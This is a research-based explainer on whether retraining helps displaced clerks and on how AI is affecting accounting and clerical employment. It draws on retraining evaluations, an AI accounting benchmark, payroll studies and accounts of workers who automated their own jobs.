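A lottery solves this problem. If all 200 clerks apply and the college draws 100 names, each group will have about 50 clerks of each kind. Both groups will earn about $35,000 on average, so the comparison will correctly show no effect.

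Programme managers can add to the bias. Some have selected the applicants most likely to do well anyway, which Mullin calls "cream skimming". Gordon Lafer of the University of Oregon, a critic of these programmes, told Mullin that some programmes count people as having finished only if they have found a job.

Lotteries understate the effect of taking a course, because some winners never turn up and some losers find a course elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers visiting a community college in Corpus Christi found a winner and a loser sitting in the same class. If 40 of every 100 winners and 20 of every 100 losers take a course that raises pay by $5,000, the average pay of the two groups will differ by only $1,000.

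### Staff help and training money

In 2008 the Department of Labor began a lottery of this kind at job centres in 28 local areas, and more than 35,000 people took part. Everyone could use basic services, such as job listings. Some could also get individual help from staff, and others could get both that help and money for a course.

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016) reports that offering people individual help had raised their earnings by about $600 a quarter, or 17 percent, fifteen months later. This implies that those not offered help earned about $3,500 a quarter, or $14,000 a year, so most of them earned much less than a typical clerk. But the help was cheap, and a dismissed clerk who hasn't applied for a job in twenty years may need it more than most.

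Access to training money on top of the staff help did not measurably raise earnings, even in the final results, which followed people for 30 months (U.S. Department of Labor, 2018). This is weaker evidence against training than it sounds, because some people without the money found courses anyway, and others who had it never took one. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a long course, since students lose earnings while they study. The courses were often modest. The Century Foundation, a think tank, puts average training spending under the 2014 law at $2,861 per dislocated worker, the official term for someone who has permanently lost a job.

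Other research on the 1998 law has had similar results for dislocated workers like the wholesaler's clerk. Mullin cites a 2016 survey by the economists Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, who found that the law's programmes raised the earnings of disadvantaged adults but seemed to leave dislocated workers worse off.

### Retraining after a trade layoff

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which also dates from 1962, was much more generous. It served people who lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer moved production abroad. Median spending was about $7,500 a year on training and $15,000 a year on extended unemployment benefits, which people could collect only while they trained. Once the Department of Labor approved a petition from a plant, everyone who lost a job there in a set period qualified, so a bookkeeper at a closed textile mill could retrain alongside the machine operators.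 The program did not cover a clerk who lost a job because the employer bought matching software.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that the department assigned petitions to investigators nearly at random, largely according to who had time, and that some investigators approved far more cases than others. If two similar factories in the same industry closed in the same month, only one set of workers might get retraining, because its petition went to a more lenient investigator.

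Those differences can be used to estimate how much approval raised earnings. In Hyman's data, drawing an investigator whose overall approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points. Suppose that workers who drew that investigator later earned $600 a year more on average. Only 6 in 100 of them were approved because of the draw, so approval must have raised those workers' earnings by about $600 ÷ 0.06, or $10,000 a year each.

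Hyman matched petitions from 4,700 plants to US Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers in 24 states and Washington, DC, between 1990 and 2011. The main estimates use 177,000 of them, who all had steady work before the layoff and earned less than $50,000 a year. A plain comparison suggested that approved workers later earned $964 a year less than workers whose petitions the department had refused. Using differences in investigators' approval rates instead, Hyman estimated that approval raised earnings by an average of $10,256 a year between the second and tenth years after the decision. The selection problem explains the difference between the two estimates.

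The gain is suspiciously large. It amounts to 38 percent of the $26,880 a year these workers earned before their layoffs. It is also an average over everyone at the approved plants, and an earlier evaluation estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took up the benefits. If only those people gained, their average gain was at least $23,000 a year, almost as much as the old job had paid. Hyman argues that low take-up means the estimate understates what training does for those who get it, but it could equally mean that the estimate is too high.

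Hyman's other main figure, a cumulative gain of about $50,000 after ten years, is easier to believe but hard to reconcile with the first, since nine years at $10,256 would total about $92,000. Part of the gap may arise because the cumulative figure counts people who disappear from the records as earning nothing. An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people who didn't take part and found little benefit, but it followed them for only four years, and its trainees finished their courses during a severe recession.

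The gains also faded. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, then pulled well ahead of those who were not approved, but their lead shrank each year until the two groups earned the same in the tenth year. Hyman thinks this happened because most trainees learned skills that employers soon stopped wanting. About 62 percent took vocational courses, and only 18 percent went to community college or took similar courses leading to a credential.

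The trainees' choices between 2001 and 2007 fit this explanation. They most often trained as computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. Most US computer operator jobs had disappeared by 2018, so many people who trained for them probably had to change jobs again.

In states where people trained for longer, the gains did not fade. This suggests that the length of a course matters, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison between investigators because states that fund longer courses may also have better colleges or stronger economies.

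In areas of high unemployment, the gains went mainly to people who moved. Approval made people there about 20 percentage points more likely to leave for another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Moving is hard for a clerk with a mortgage and a spouse who works locally.

The programme returned almost 50 percent a year to trainees, whose only cost in the calculation was lost earnings. Hyman estimates that the return to society was between 0 and 9.1 percent, after allowing for the economic harm done by the taxes that paid for the programme.

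### What the courses teach

*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2002) followed long-serving workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s. About 15 percent completed community college courses around that time, and more than half of these students were 35 or older. The equivalent of a full year of college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women.

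The average combines courses with very different results. Quantitative and technical courses raised earnings by 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, according to a summary by SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows technology policy. The other courses must have raised earnings by less than the average. If quantitative and technical courses made up half the total, for example, the rest would have raised men's earnings by about 4 percent and women's not at all.

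Workers were not randomly assigned to courses. Jacobson and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between workers and for the temporary dip in pay just after people leave college. But people who were already good with numbers, or had a job lined up, were probably more likely to choose technical courses and would have done better than others even without them, so the 29 percent estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

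Suppose a clerk who earned the median $50,670 loses 25 percent of her pay after a mass layoff, as the Pennsylvania workers did, and now earns about $38,000. An average year of college would raise her pay by about $4,900 and recover two-fifths of the loss. A year of technical courses would raise it by about $11,000 and recover nearly all of the loss. Technical courses include more than programming, and clerks have an advantage in some of them because they already work with numbers.

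### Training for one industry

The most successful US experiments have been sectoral programmes, which train low-wage workers for jobs in an industry that is hiring locally. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed several randomised trials and found that the programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent after training. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment.

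These programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, then hold a lottery among those who pass, so the screening doesn't bias the results. But the results hold only for people who would pass, and a public programme that has to take everyone shouldn't be expected to do as well.

The programmes give graduates a certificate that the industry recognises. Employers have little reason to pay for such certificates. If a wholesaler spends $5,000 on one for a clerk, a rival can hire the clerk away for slightly higher pay without having paid for the training. Katz and colleagues think firms probably provide too little of this training because they fear such poaching. The programmes also work with employers, so they know which jobs are open and can get interviews for people whom those firms would otherwise overlook. Career coaching and other support during the course help people finish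 it.

These gains may not carry over to other programmes or workers. WorkAdvance, the trial that Katz and colleagues examined most closely, enrolled 2,564 people with four providers. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* notes that the trial's earlier reports found gains for some providers in some years. The participants also started from low pay. A shop worker who earns $22,000 and gains 34 percent ends up with about $29,500, which would be a large pay cut for a clerk who used to earn $50,000. To help the clerk, a programme would have to lead to jobs that pay about as much as the one that disappeared, and those often require a degree.

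### Longer courses and longer follow-up

Most training looks ineffective if the evaluation stops too early. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people and found average effects close to zero in the short run. The effects grew two to three years after people finished, especially for programmes that taught skills. Women and the long-term unemployed gained more than others. Programmes were also more likely to work in a recession, perhaps because people give up less paid work to study when jobs are scarce.

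Taken with Hyman's results, this suggests that the earnings of trainees on a typical short course fall at first, rise for several years and then drift back towards those of people who did not train. Almost none of these studies ran long enough to cover the whole pattern.

The strongest evidence for longer courses comes from Denmark. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) studied workers who could no longer do their old jobs after accidents at work. They used a quirk in Danish admission rules. A qualified carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener with an otherwise similar qualification must first complete three more years of high school (plausiblyexog 2023, a newsletter on research design). Few injured gardeners do that, so comparing the two groups shows how a degree affects people with similar injuries and backgrounds.

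The injured workers who took degrees returned to full-time work and earned 25 percent more than before the accident. Similar workers without higher education ended up on disability benefits. The government recovered four times what it spent on the courses, according to the 2023 version of the paper. Humlum told the American Economic Association that the programmes took three to four years and were not cheap. Tuition was almost free, and students received a basic income while they studied.

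A bookkeeping clerk who studies to become an accountant builds on existing knowledge, as the carpenters' degree built on what they knew about buildings. That similarity is encouraging, but the Danish workers had lost a physical ability and moved to desk jobs, while the clerk would be moving from one desk job to another that software may also change. Clerks also have less to gain from a degree, because most find other work after being dismissed, whereas many of the Danes would otherwise have gone onto permanent disability benefits.

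### A clerk of 55 and a clerk of 30

Two clerks who lose the same job may rightly make different decisions about retraining. The table shows what a full year at college would be worth in total to the clerk who now earns $38,000, if she gives up a year's pay to study and works until she is 65. It uses the Washington State estimates for women and leaves out tuition and interest. In the "fading" rows, the gain shrinks each year by a tenth of its original size, roughly the pattern that Hyman found.

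| Course | Clerk aged 55 | Clerk aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, gain lasts | +$6,000 | +$130,000 |
| Average, gain fades | −$11,000 | −$11,000 |
| Technical, gain lasts | +$61,000 | +$337,000 |
| Technical, gain fades | +$22,000 | +$23,000 |

Age makes a large difference to the value of retraining only if the gain lasts. For the younger clerk, the most important question is therefore whether a skill will still be valuable in fifteen years, and she can justify spending longer learning it. An accounting degree would fit the evidence best, particularly if she already has some college credits, but many people cannot go three or four years without a wage in a country where tuition is not free.

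The older clerk loses about $8,000 if she takes an average course and retires at 62, even if the earnings gain lasts. Displaced workers her age often retire early. In Washington State, the older ones were less likely to go to college, which may have been sensible. She would probably do better with individual help finding a job quickly, a short course in the accounting software local firms use, or wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost wages when a new job pays less.

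Both clerks would give up less by studying if they could not find work anyway, or if they could study in the evenings.

### What US workers can get now

Trade Adjustment Assistance has been closed to new applicants since July 1, 2022, when a termination clause in the law took effect. The U.S. Department of Labor cannot accept petitions or decide those already filed. On March 3, 2025, it had 1,147 petitions waiting, covering 192,296 workers. Workers who qualified before the cut-off can still get help, and Congress provided $50.3 million for the programme in 2026, compared with nearly $1 billion in 2010. The administration has asked for $28.8 million for 2027. A House bill introduced in March 2026 would reopen the programme.

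The Trump administration wants to restructure most of the rest. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *America's Talent Strategy* (2025) says that training programmes receive federal money whether or not they lead to well-paid jobs. It proposes merging programmes under the name "Make America Skilled Again", which would combine 11 of them into a single grant to the states, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. The National Skills Coalition, an advocacy group, objects that people would lose support tailored to their needs. SSTI reports that the strategy would also abolish a jobs programme for older people, which the administration calls ineffective.

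In 2025 Congress opened Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job-training courses of 8 to 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. These courses are shorter than the 22 weeks that Ginzberg thought too brief in the 1960s. The law requires them to meet targets for completion and job placement, but courses can easily achieve good placement rates by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway.

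In 2026 the Department of Labor also offered about $50 million in Rapid Reskill Employment Recovery National Dislocated Worker Grants. Trade Adjustment Assistance spent $13,623 per person on training, according to The Century Foundation, and at that rate the grants would train about 3,700 people. Lafer told Manufacturing Dive that nobody comes out of such grants with what anyone would call a new trade. The grants favour manufacturing, aerospace, energy and construction. A dismissed accounts clerk could in principle use one to train as a welder, but she would no longer use what she knows about ledgers and suppliers. The injured Danish carpenters, by contrast, did well by building on what they already knew.

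## What is AI doing to accounting and clerical jobs?

A dismissed clerk who studies to become an accountant is relying on employers still needing accountants when she graduates. AI has already passed the profession's exams. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, given ten sample questions and answers, averaged 85 percent across four of them, including the one for Certified Public Accountants. But exam questions contain all the facts a candidate needs, whereas staff in an accounts office have to find the facts first, and some of the information they find is wrong.

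### Closing the books

Benchek and colleagues built a test that is closer to the job. Most of them work at Mercor, which hires professionals to write tests and training material for AI, and they developed the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Forty-two accounting experts invented ten companies and froze each one at the end of a month, when accountants "close the books" by checking that the accounts show everything that happened that month and fixing whatever doesn't match. Each company comes with accounting software and a large folder of spreadsheets, PDFs and other files.

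The experts then wrote 160 tasks. Each is a short request like one a manager might send, with no list of files and no instructions on method. An AI model has to find and read an average of seven or eight files to answer each request.

| Type of task | What it involves | Tasks | Best score by any model, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Comparing two records and explaining or correcting the differences | 61 | 59.4% |
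| Data entry | Posting transactions, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% |
| Variance analysis | Explaining why results differ from the budget or an earlier period | 28 | 57.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | Working out, for example, costs that belong to the month but that nobody has billed yet | 45 | 51.0% |

Every task has a checklist of about 14 items, such as giving a total correctly or spotting a bill in the wrong account. A separate AI model marks the final answer against the checklist, and its marks agreed with human experts' marks 97 percent of the time. A model's score is the average share of items it gets right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest overall, at 56.4 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6 percent.

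Getting a whole task right was much rarer. Each of the nine models tried all 160 tasks eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5 percent of the tasks perfectly at least once, more than any other model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but all eight of its attempts were perfect on only 2.6 percent of the tasks, or about four. For 93 tasks, no model produced a perfect answer.

In one of the practice tasks, a law firm wanted to know whether it had properly recorded the costs it paid on clients' behalf. Muse Spark 1.1 reported that two of the firm's records agreed because both showed a balance of zero. But the balance should not have been zero, because the firm had booked $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as its own expense instead of as costs advanced to a client. The model had found the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the document that governed how to treat them. It got 11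 of the 24 items on the checklist.

The best models usually found the right files. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the top three, and reasoning errors were the main problem in 59 to 79 percent of them, depending on the model. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Scores rose by about 1 percentage point on average when the models ran in a setup that imitated Ramp's own. Benchek and colleagues concluded that progress would have to come mainly from better models.

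Better models arrived within months. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 71.5 percent by late 2026, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now uses 100 tasks instead of 160, and the dropped tasks may have been harder or easier. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first attempt.

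Ordinary month-end work is probably easier than this test. Mercor chose companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly, so the test leaves out much of what AI already does well. It also leaves out tax, audit and anything that requires asking a person a question, which is a large part of what the wholesaler's clerk does when a delivery is short. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers the audit work that firms give to junior staff, with 45 tasks on completing an auditor's working papers and 45 on reviewing them.

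*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI when the computing, plus the time people spend checking and correcting the result, costs less than having people do the work. Suppose a task takes a clerk an hour, which costs the firm $24. If checking and correcting the AI's version takes 15 minutes, or $6, the firm saves money as long as the computing costs less than $18. If it takes 50 minutes, or $20, the computing has to cost less than $4.

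If a system gets 70 percent of items right and gives no sign of which ones are wrong, somebody has to check them all, whereas at 99 percent spot checks may be enough. So the improvement from 70 to 99 percent could affect clerks' jobs more than all the progress before it, and a slow start in offices would be weak evidence of what comes next.

The computing itself is already fairly cheap. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 per attempt, Claude Fable 5 used about $32 and Muse Spark 1.1 about $5, and their scores were within four points of each other. At the median clerk's pay, those amounts equal roughly 80 and 13 minutes of wages.

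### Accountants who work with AI

Offices can also have an accountant supervise the AI. Choi and Xie studied this arrangement in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025; published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2026). They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, nearly all of them users of one company's AI-based accounting software, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The software suggests an account for each transaction, with a confidence level.

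Accountants who used AI extensively spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, and more time talking to clients and checking quality. AI users also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, typically about two weeks after the month ended instead of about three (*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, 2025, an economics blog).

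Firms whose accountants used AI sorted their transactions into 12 percent more accounts, so by the study's measure their books did not get worse. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals, which makes a report easier to analyse. However, more accounts do not necessarily mean more accurate books.

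The most quoted result is that AI users supported 55 percent more clients a week, but CFO Brew (2025) reports that they did not have significantly more clients overall. They seem to have worked on more of their clients' accounts in any given week. An accountant with 20 clients might work on nine of them in a week instead of six. The result therefore doesn't show that the same clients would need about 35 percent fewer accountants, as they would if every accountant could look after 55 percent more clients. AI users also billed 21 percent more hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, so at least some of the time they saved may have gone into extra paid work.

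All of these comparisons have the weakness that made training programmes hard to judge. The accountants chose whether to use AI, and those with many clients had more reason to try it. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in the registration of a follow-up experiment, for which they planned to recruit about 300 accountants and give only some of them AI. In a small pilot, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This result supports the claim about categorising, but not the larger claims about clients and billing.

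Experienced accountants used AI more for simple work, such as categorising transactions, and less for harder work, such as accruals. They were more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low. Murray reports that junior staff tended to accept its suggestions even when it had flagged them as uncertain, and gained less from it. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general often followed the software on uncertain transactions, and that 62 percent of those surveyed worried about AI's errors. Murray reports that 37 percent worried about job stability.

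Clerks have more reason to worry than accountants, because data entry fills much of the week for many clerks but only a modest part of an accountant's. Software that takes over data entry helps the accountant, but it does the work that a clerk in the same office is there to do. An accountant who used to hand a box of receipts to a clerk may now photograph them instead. This is an inference, since Choi and Xie did not study clerks, but it fits the history of the spreadsheet, which also helped accountants more than clerks.

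### What the payroll records show

Saving three and a half hours a week would, in principle, let a large firm leave some posts unfilled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect across the whole economy in the August 2026 revision of their payroll study. Their data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and checked the results against records of what people use Claude for.

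They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were later about 89. There would have been about 110 if employment had grown as fast as it did in the less exposed occupations. The shortfall of 21 is 19 percent of 110, the study's headline figure. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

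Firms opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals would have made separations (people leaving or losing their jobs) rise faster in exposed occupations, but separations fell there by at least as much as elsewhere. Base pay did not diverge much either. The wholesaler's five clerks might therefore notice no change, while the firm stops advertising for a trainee. The local phone companies also hired fewer young women after they installed the dial, although they dismissed their existing operators too.

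By the simpler measure that the study now uses, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The 2025 version of the study led with a 13 percent decline, but that figure was adjusted for changes that affected each firm as a whole, so comparing it with the 19 percent figure overstates the growth.

Applying the 19 percent to accounting would also be a mistake, because that figure is an average over very different jobs. About 30 percent of the occupations in the most exposed group employed more young people in 2026 than in 2022. The study also found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on the use of Claude to automate its tasks. The difference shrank steadily with age. These results bear on accounting because matching and posting look like the kind of work that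 people hand over entirely.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also report that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Accounting rules are highly codified, but clerks also use knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier bills twice, and trainees haven't had time to learn it.

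Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know how much of this AI caused, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. The most serious reason concerns education. Employment of young workers grew by about 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. The gap halves to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero by the usual standard.

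Employers may have cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, which would affect exposed occupations because they employ many graduates. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that college teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The second explanation has some support, because the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, a category that includes most clerical jobs.

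Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic. But by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations were roughly back to where they had been before the pandemic, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so borrowing costs are a poor explanation.

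Finally, the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations. Very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees, so it provides little evidence about, for example, bookkeepers who work for cafés.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If firms are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. They focused on June to August 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage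 points higher than in the rest of the year.

The unemployment rate for young graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate excludes. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

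The household survey's unemployment figures are weaker evidence against the payroll study than they seem. A new accounting graduate who can't find a junior post and takes a restaurant job doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she does add to the shortfall in the payroll records. The comparison with the previous four summers is also better at detecting a sudden jump than a gap that has widened a little every year since 2022. And the survey includes few people aged 22 to 25 with a degree in any one month, so it could miss a modest effect.

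Still, if AI had shut large numbers of graduates out of work altogether, Fairlie and Wu should have seen it by last summer.

Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, ask what the statistics would look like if AI were going to displace many workers but had only begun to. They examined the jobs that US businesses created and cut up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no difference between industries with more and less exposure to language models. Their model suggests that this is weak evidence, because gradual adoption of AI would leave payrolls in early 2026 looking almost the same as if AI had no effect on jobs. In the model, a sudden improvement in AI that every firm adopted at once would cut the hours that firms hire by 4.6 percent. If the same improvement spread over seven years, which they think is closer to what is happening, hours would dip by only a quarter of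 a percent and recover after about seven years.

A dip of a quarter of a percent in employment would be small for the US economy, which has about 170 million jobs. But it would equal about 425,000 jobs, more than a quarter of all the clerks' jobs in the country.

Employment recovers in the model partly because people start new businesses, which take time to begin hiring. Between 1982 and 1998, when computers spread through offices, new firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year while existing firms lost a net of about one million. In the industries most exposed to automation, the losses at existing firms came early and are well measured, but the later gains at new firms are much less certain. Other researchers have found that business formation is rising by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI helps people start a business. That may help employment overall, but a business that uses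 AI software from the start may never hire a clerk.

### Fewer advertisements for accountants

Unlike these studies, one summarised in UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *AI and the accounting profession* looks at accounting on its own. Four accounting researchers searched more than 76 million job advertisements from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023 for those that asked for both AI and accounting skills. For each specialist with both skills, a company posted on average about five fewer advertisements that required accounting skills, and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist.

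The companies' accounting did not seem to get worse. They filed annual reports about five days sooner, forecast their tax more accurately, and were no more likely to have to correct their published results. A typical company's audit costs also fell by about $425,000. That money would have gone to an outside accounting firm, so some of the lost work may have been done by that firm's staff, who don't appear in the company's own job advertisements.

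This is the most direct evidence that AI reduces demand for accountants, but the data end in 2023 and mostly cover older machine learning, so it provides little evidence about systems that can read a folder of invoices and write a report. The study also counts advertisements for accountants rather than jobs. A company that has trouble finding accountants, since fewer students have been choosing the subject, may hire a specialist to automate the work instead. It would then advertise for fewer accountants and employ more AI specialists without having displaced anyone. Fewer than 3 percent of advertisements in each area of accounting listed AI skills, so the total effect up to 2023 was small whatever the cause.

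John Gallemore, one of the researchers, expects there to be fewer accountants, each getting more done. He thinks a company that once needed 10 or 20 juniors might need two to oversee the process. The payroll study is consistent with this, since juniors are the workers firms have stopped hiring.

Some research finds that jobs are safer at firms that adopt AI. *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a study of AI spending and workforce records at nearly 22,000 US companies up to February 2026. Accounting jobs can still disappear at these firms, because a growing company can add salespeople while its accounts department shrinks. Growing companies may also be better able to afford AI, as with the Dutch firms that were already adding staff faster before they automated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give this as one reason comparisons of firms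 with and without AI have not settled how AI affects jobs.

### The official forecast

The US government forecasts a comparatively mild decline in clerks' jobs, of 6 percent between 2025 and 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative work as a whole to lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. It expects the group that includes accountants to grow faster than total employment.

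The agency expects AI to reduce demand for several office occupations. But it bases its projections on past relationships between output, productivity and jobs, and adjusts them for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. It says its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past.

The Bureau assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so its projections can show jobs moving between occupations but could never show AI causing mass unemployment. It also says that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its projections would show higher output and productivity but the same number of jobs. In Bessen's terms, that amounts to assuming that customers will buy enough extra to keep everyone employed. AI might well raise productivity more in some industries than in others,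 but the Bureau says it has no data to estimate the differences, so it leaves them out.

The projected decline in clerks' jobs is odd even without AI, because it is only half as fast as the decline since 2012. If the decline continued at its recent pace, the United States would lose about 180,000 clerks' jobs by 2035 instead of the projected 85,600. Most of that recent decline happened before software could read an invoice, look up the order and write to the supplier.

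## Does being able to automate your own job protect you?

Clerks can use the same AI systems as their employers, so a clerk could automate matching or posting before the employer buys a program to do it. The clerk might then gain some free time, or become the person who runs the new system. Most of the evidence suggests that this advantage lasts only until employers, clients or rivals have the same tools.

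### A clerk who needs only ten hours a week

Suppose the wholesaler's five clerks do similar work. Each works 40 hours a week and earns the median clerk's pay of $50,670 a year. One writes scripts that cut her work to 10 hours a week. The business isn't growing, and the office has no other work to assign.

If she tells nobody, she keeps the other 30 hours. She still earns about $974 a week, which is now $97 for each hour she works instead of $24. She could spend the time with her children if she works from home, but she has to look busy if she works at the office. She can't mention the scripts when she asks for a raise, and the secret may come out the first time a colleague covers for her.

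If a clerk at a wholesaler tells her manager that she has automated her work, the firm can copy her scripts to the other four clerks' computers. Most employment contracts give the employer whatever staff develop on company time (Merchant 2018, *The Coders Programming Themselves Out of a Job*, The Atlantic), so she can't charge for them. The office's work shrinks from 200 hours a week to 50, which two clerks can easily do, and the firm saves about $152,000 a year in wages by cutting the other three jobs. She will probably keep her job because she understands the scripts. A 10 percent raise would give her about $5,000 a year, or 3 percent of what she saved the firm.

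If a vendor sells the wholesaler a program that does the same work, the office again needs two clerks, but she has no special claim to either job. The vendor's price also limits what her scripts are worth to the firm. If the program costs $20,000 a year, the manager has no reason to pay her more than that for her scripts.

| | She keeps it secret | She tells her manager | A vendor sells the firm the same tool |
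|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks the office needs | 5, as far as the manager knows | 2 | 2 |
| Firm's yearly saving in wages | None | $152,000 | $152,000, minus the vendor's fee |
| What she gets | 30 free hours a week | A fairly safe job, perhaps a raise | A 2-in-5 chance of staying, if the firm chooses at random |
| Her four colleagues | Notice nothing | Three lose their jobs | Two or three lose their jobs |

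She is better off keeping her script secret as long as no vendor calls and no colleague writes a similar one. Once she expects either, she is better off telling the manager first, which raises her chance of staying from 40 percent to near certainty. Any colleague with a script has the same reason to tell the manager first, and the office shrinks as soon as anyone does. Her skill gives her an advantage over her four colleagues but does not protect the five of them as a group.

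### People who automated their own jobs

Merchant corresponded with about a dozen programmers who said they had fully or almost fully automated their jobs, and described others who had posted online about doing so. Their work included data entry, report writing and inventory management, which is similar to what clerks do.

One of them, whom Merchant calls Gary, worked for a hotel chain in the 1990s and learned to code after hours. In about three months he built a Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet that did his entire job. He didn't tell his bosses exactly what he had done. He used the free time to learn the hotel's other systems and became the person who fixed them. When he left, he gave his boss the program on a diskette.

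Todd Hilehoffer, who compiled reports for a Pennsylvania insurance company, told his bosses he had automated his work. They were impressed but had no other work for him, so he played chess online for six to nine months until they promoted him.

Other workers said they lost their jobs after automating them. A quality-assurance worker wrote on Reddit that he had done about 50 hours of real work in six years, and that his employer fired him when it found out. Another wrote that his company took the program he had built, showed a replacement how to run it, and dismissed him to save about $30,000 a year in salary. A third programmer, who had automated a job that was mostly data entry, asked an online forum whether it was wrong not to tell his employers. According to Light Reading's *Programmer Secretly Automates Most of His Own Job*, he feared that they would take the program and get rid of him.

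These accounts show that all the outcomes in the table can happen, but not how often. Most of the people were anonymous, nobody could check their stories, and a worker who saves two hours a week with a script, with no further consequences, has little reason to post about it online. In all the accounts, the employer's situation mattered at least as much as the code. Hilehoffer and the man whose employer replaced him both handed over working programs, but Hilehoffer was promoted and the other man was fired.

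Some workers share their scripts with one another but not with management. A coder whom Merchant calls Jordan once accidentally made an entire department redundant by automating its work. He and his colleagues now keep such tools to themselves, a kind of informal, secret version of the collective agreements that unions negotiate over new technology.

Workers have less reason to hide their automation when the company asks for it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Harnessing Grassroots Automation* describes how six companies, including AT&T, the accounting firm PwC and the electrical supplies distributor Wesco, have taught staff without technical backgrounds to automate parts of their own work. Many such schemes use robotic process automation, software that repeats the clicks and keystrokes a person would make. Someone in human resources, for example, might build a program that copies candidates'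 details from one system to another. The companies do this partly because they have too few IT staff to build everything they want, and partly because the people who do a job know which parts of it waste time.

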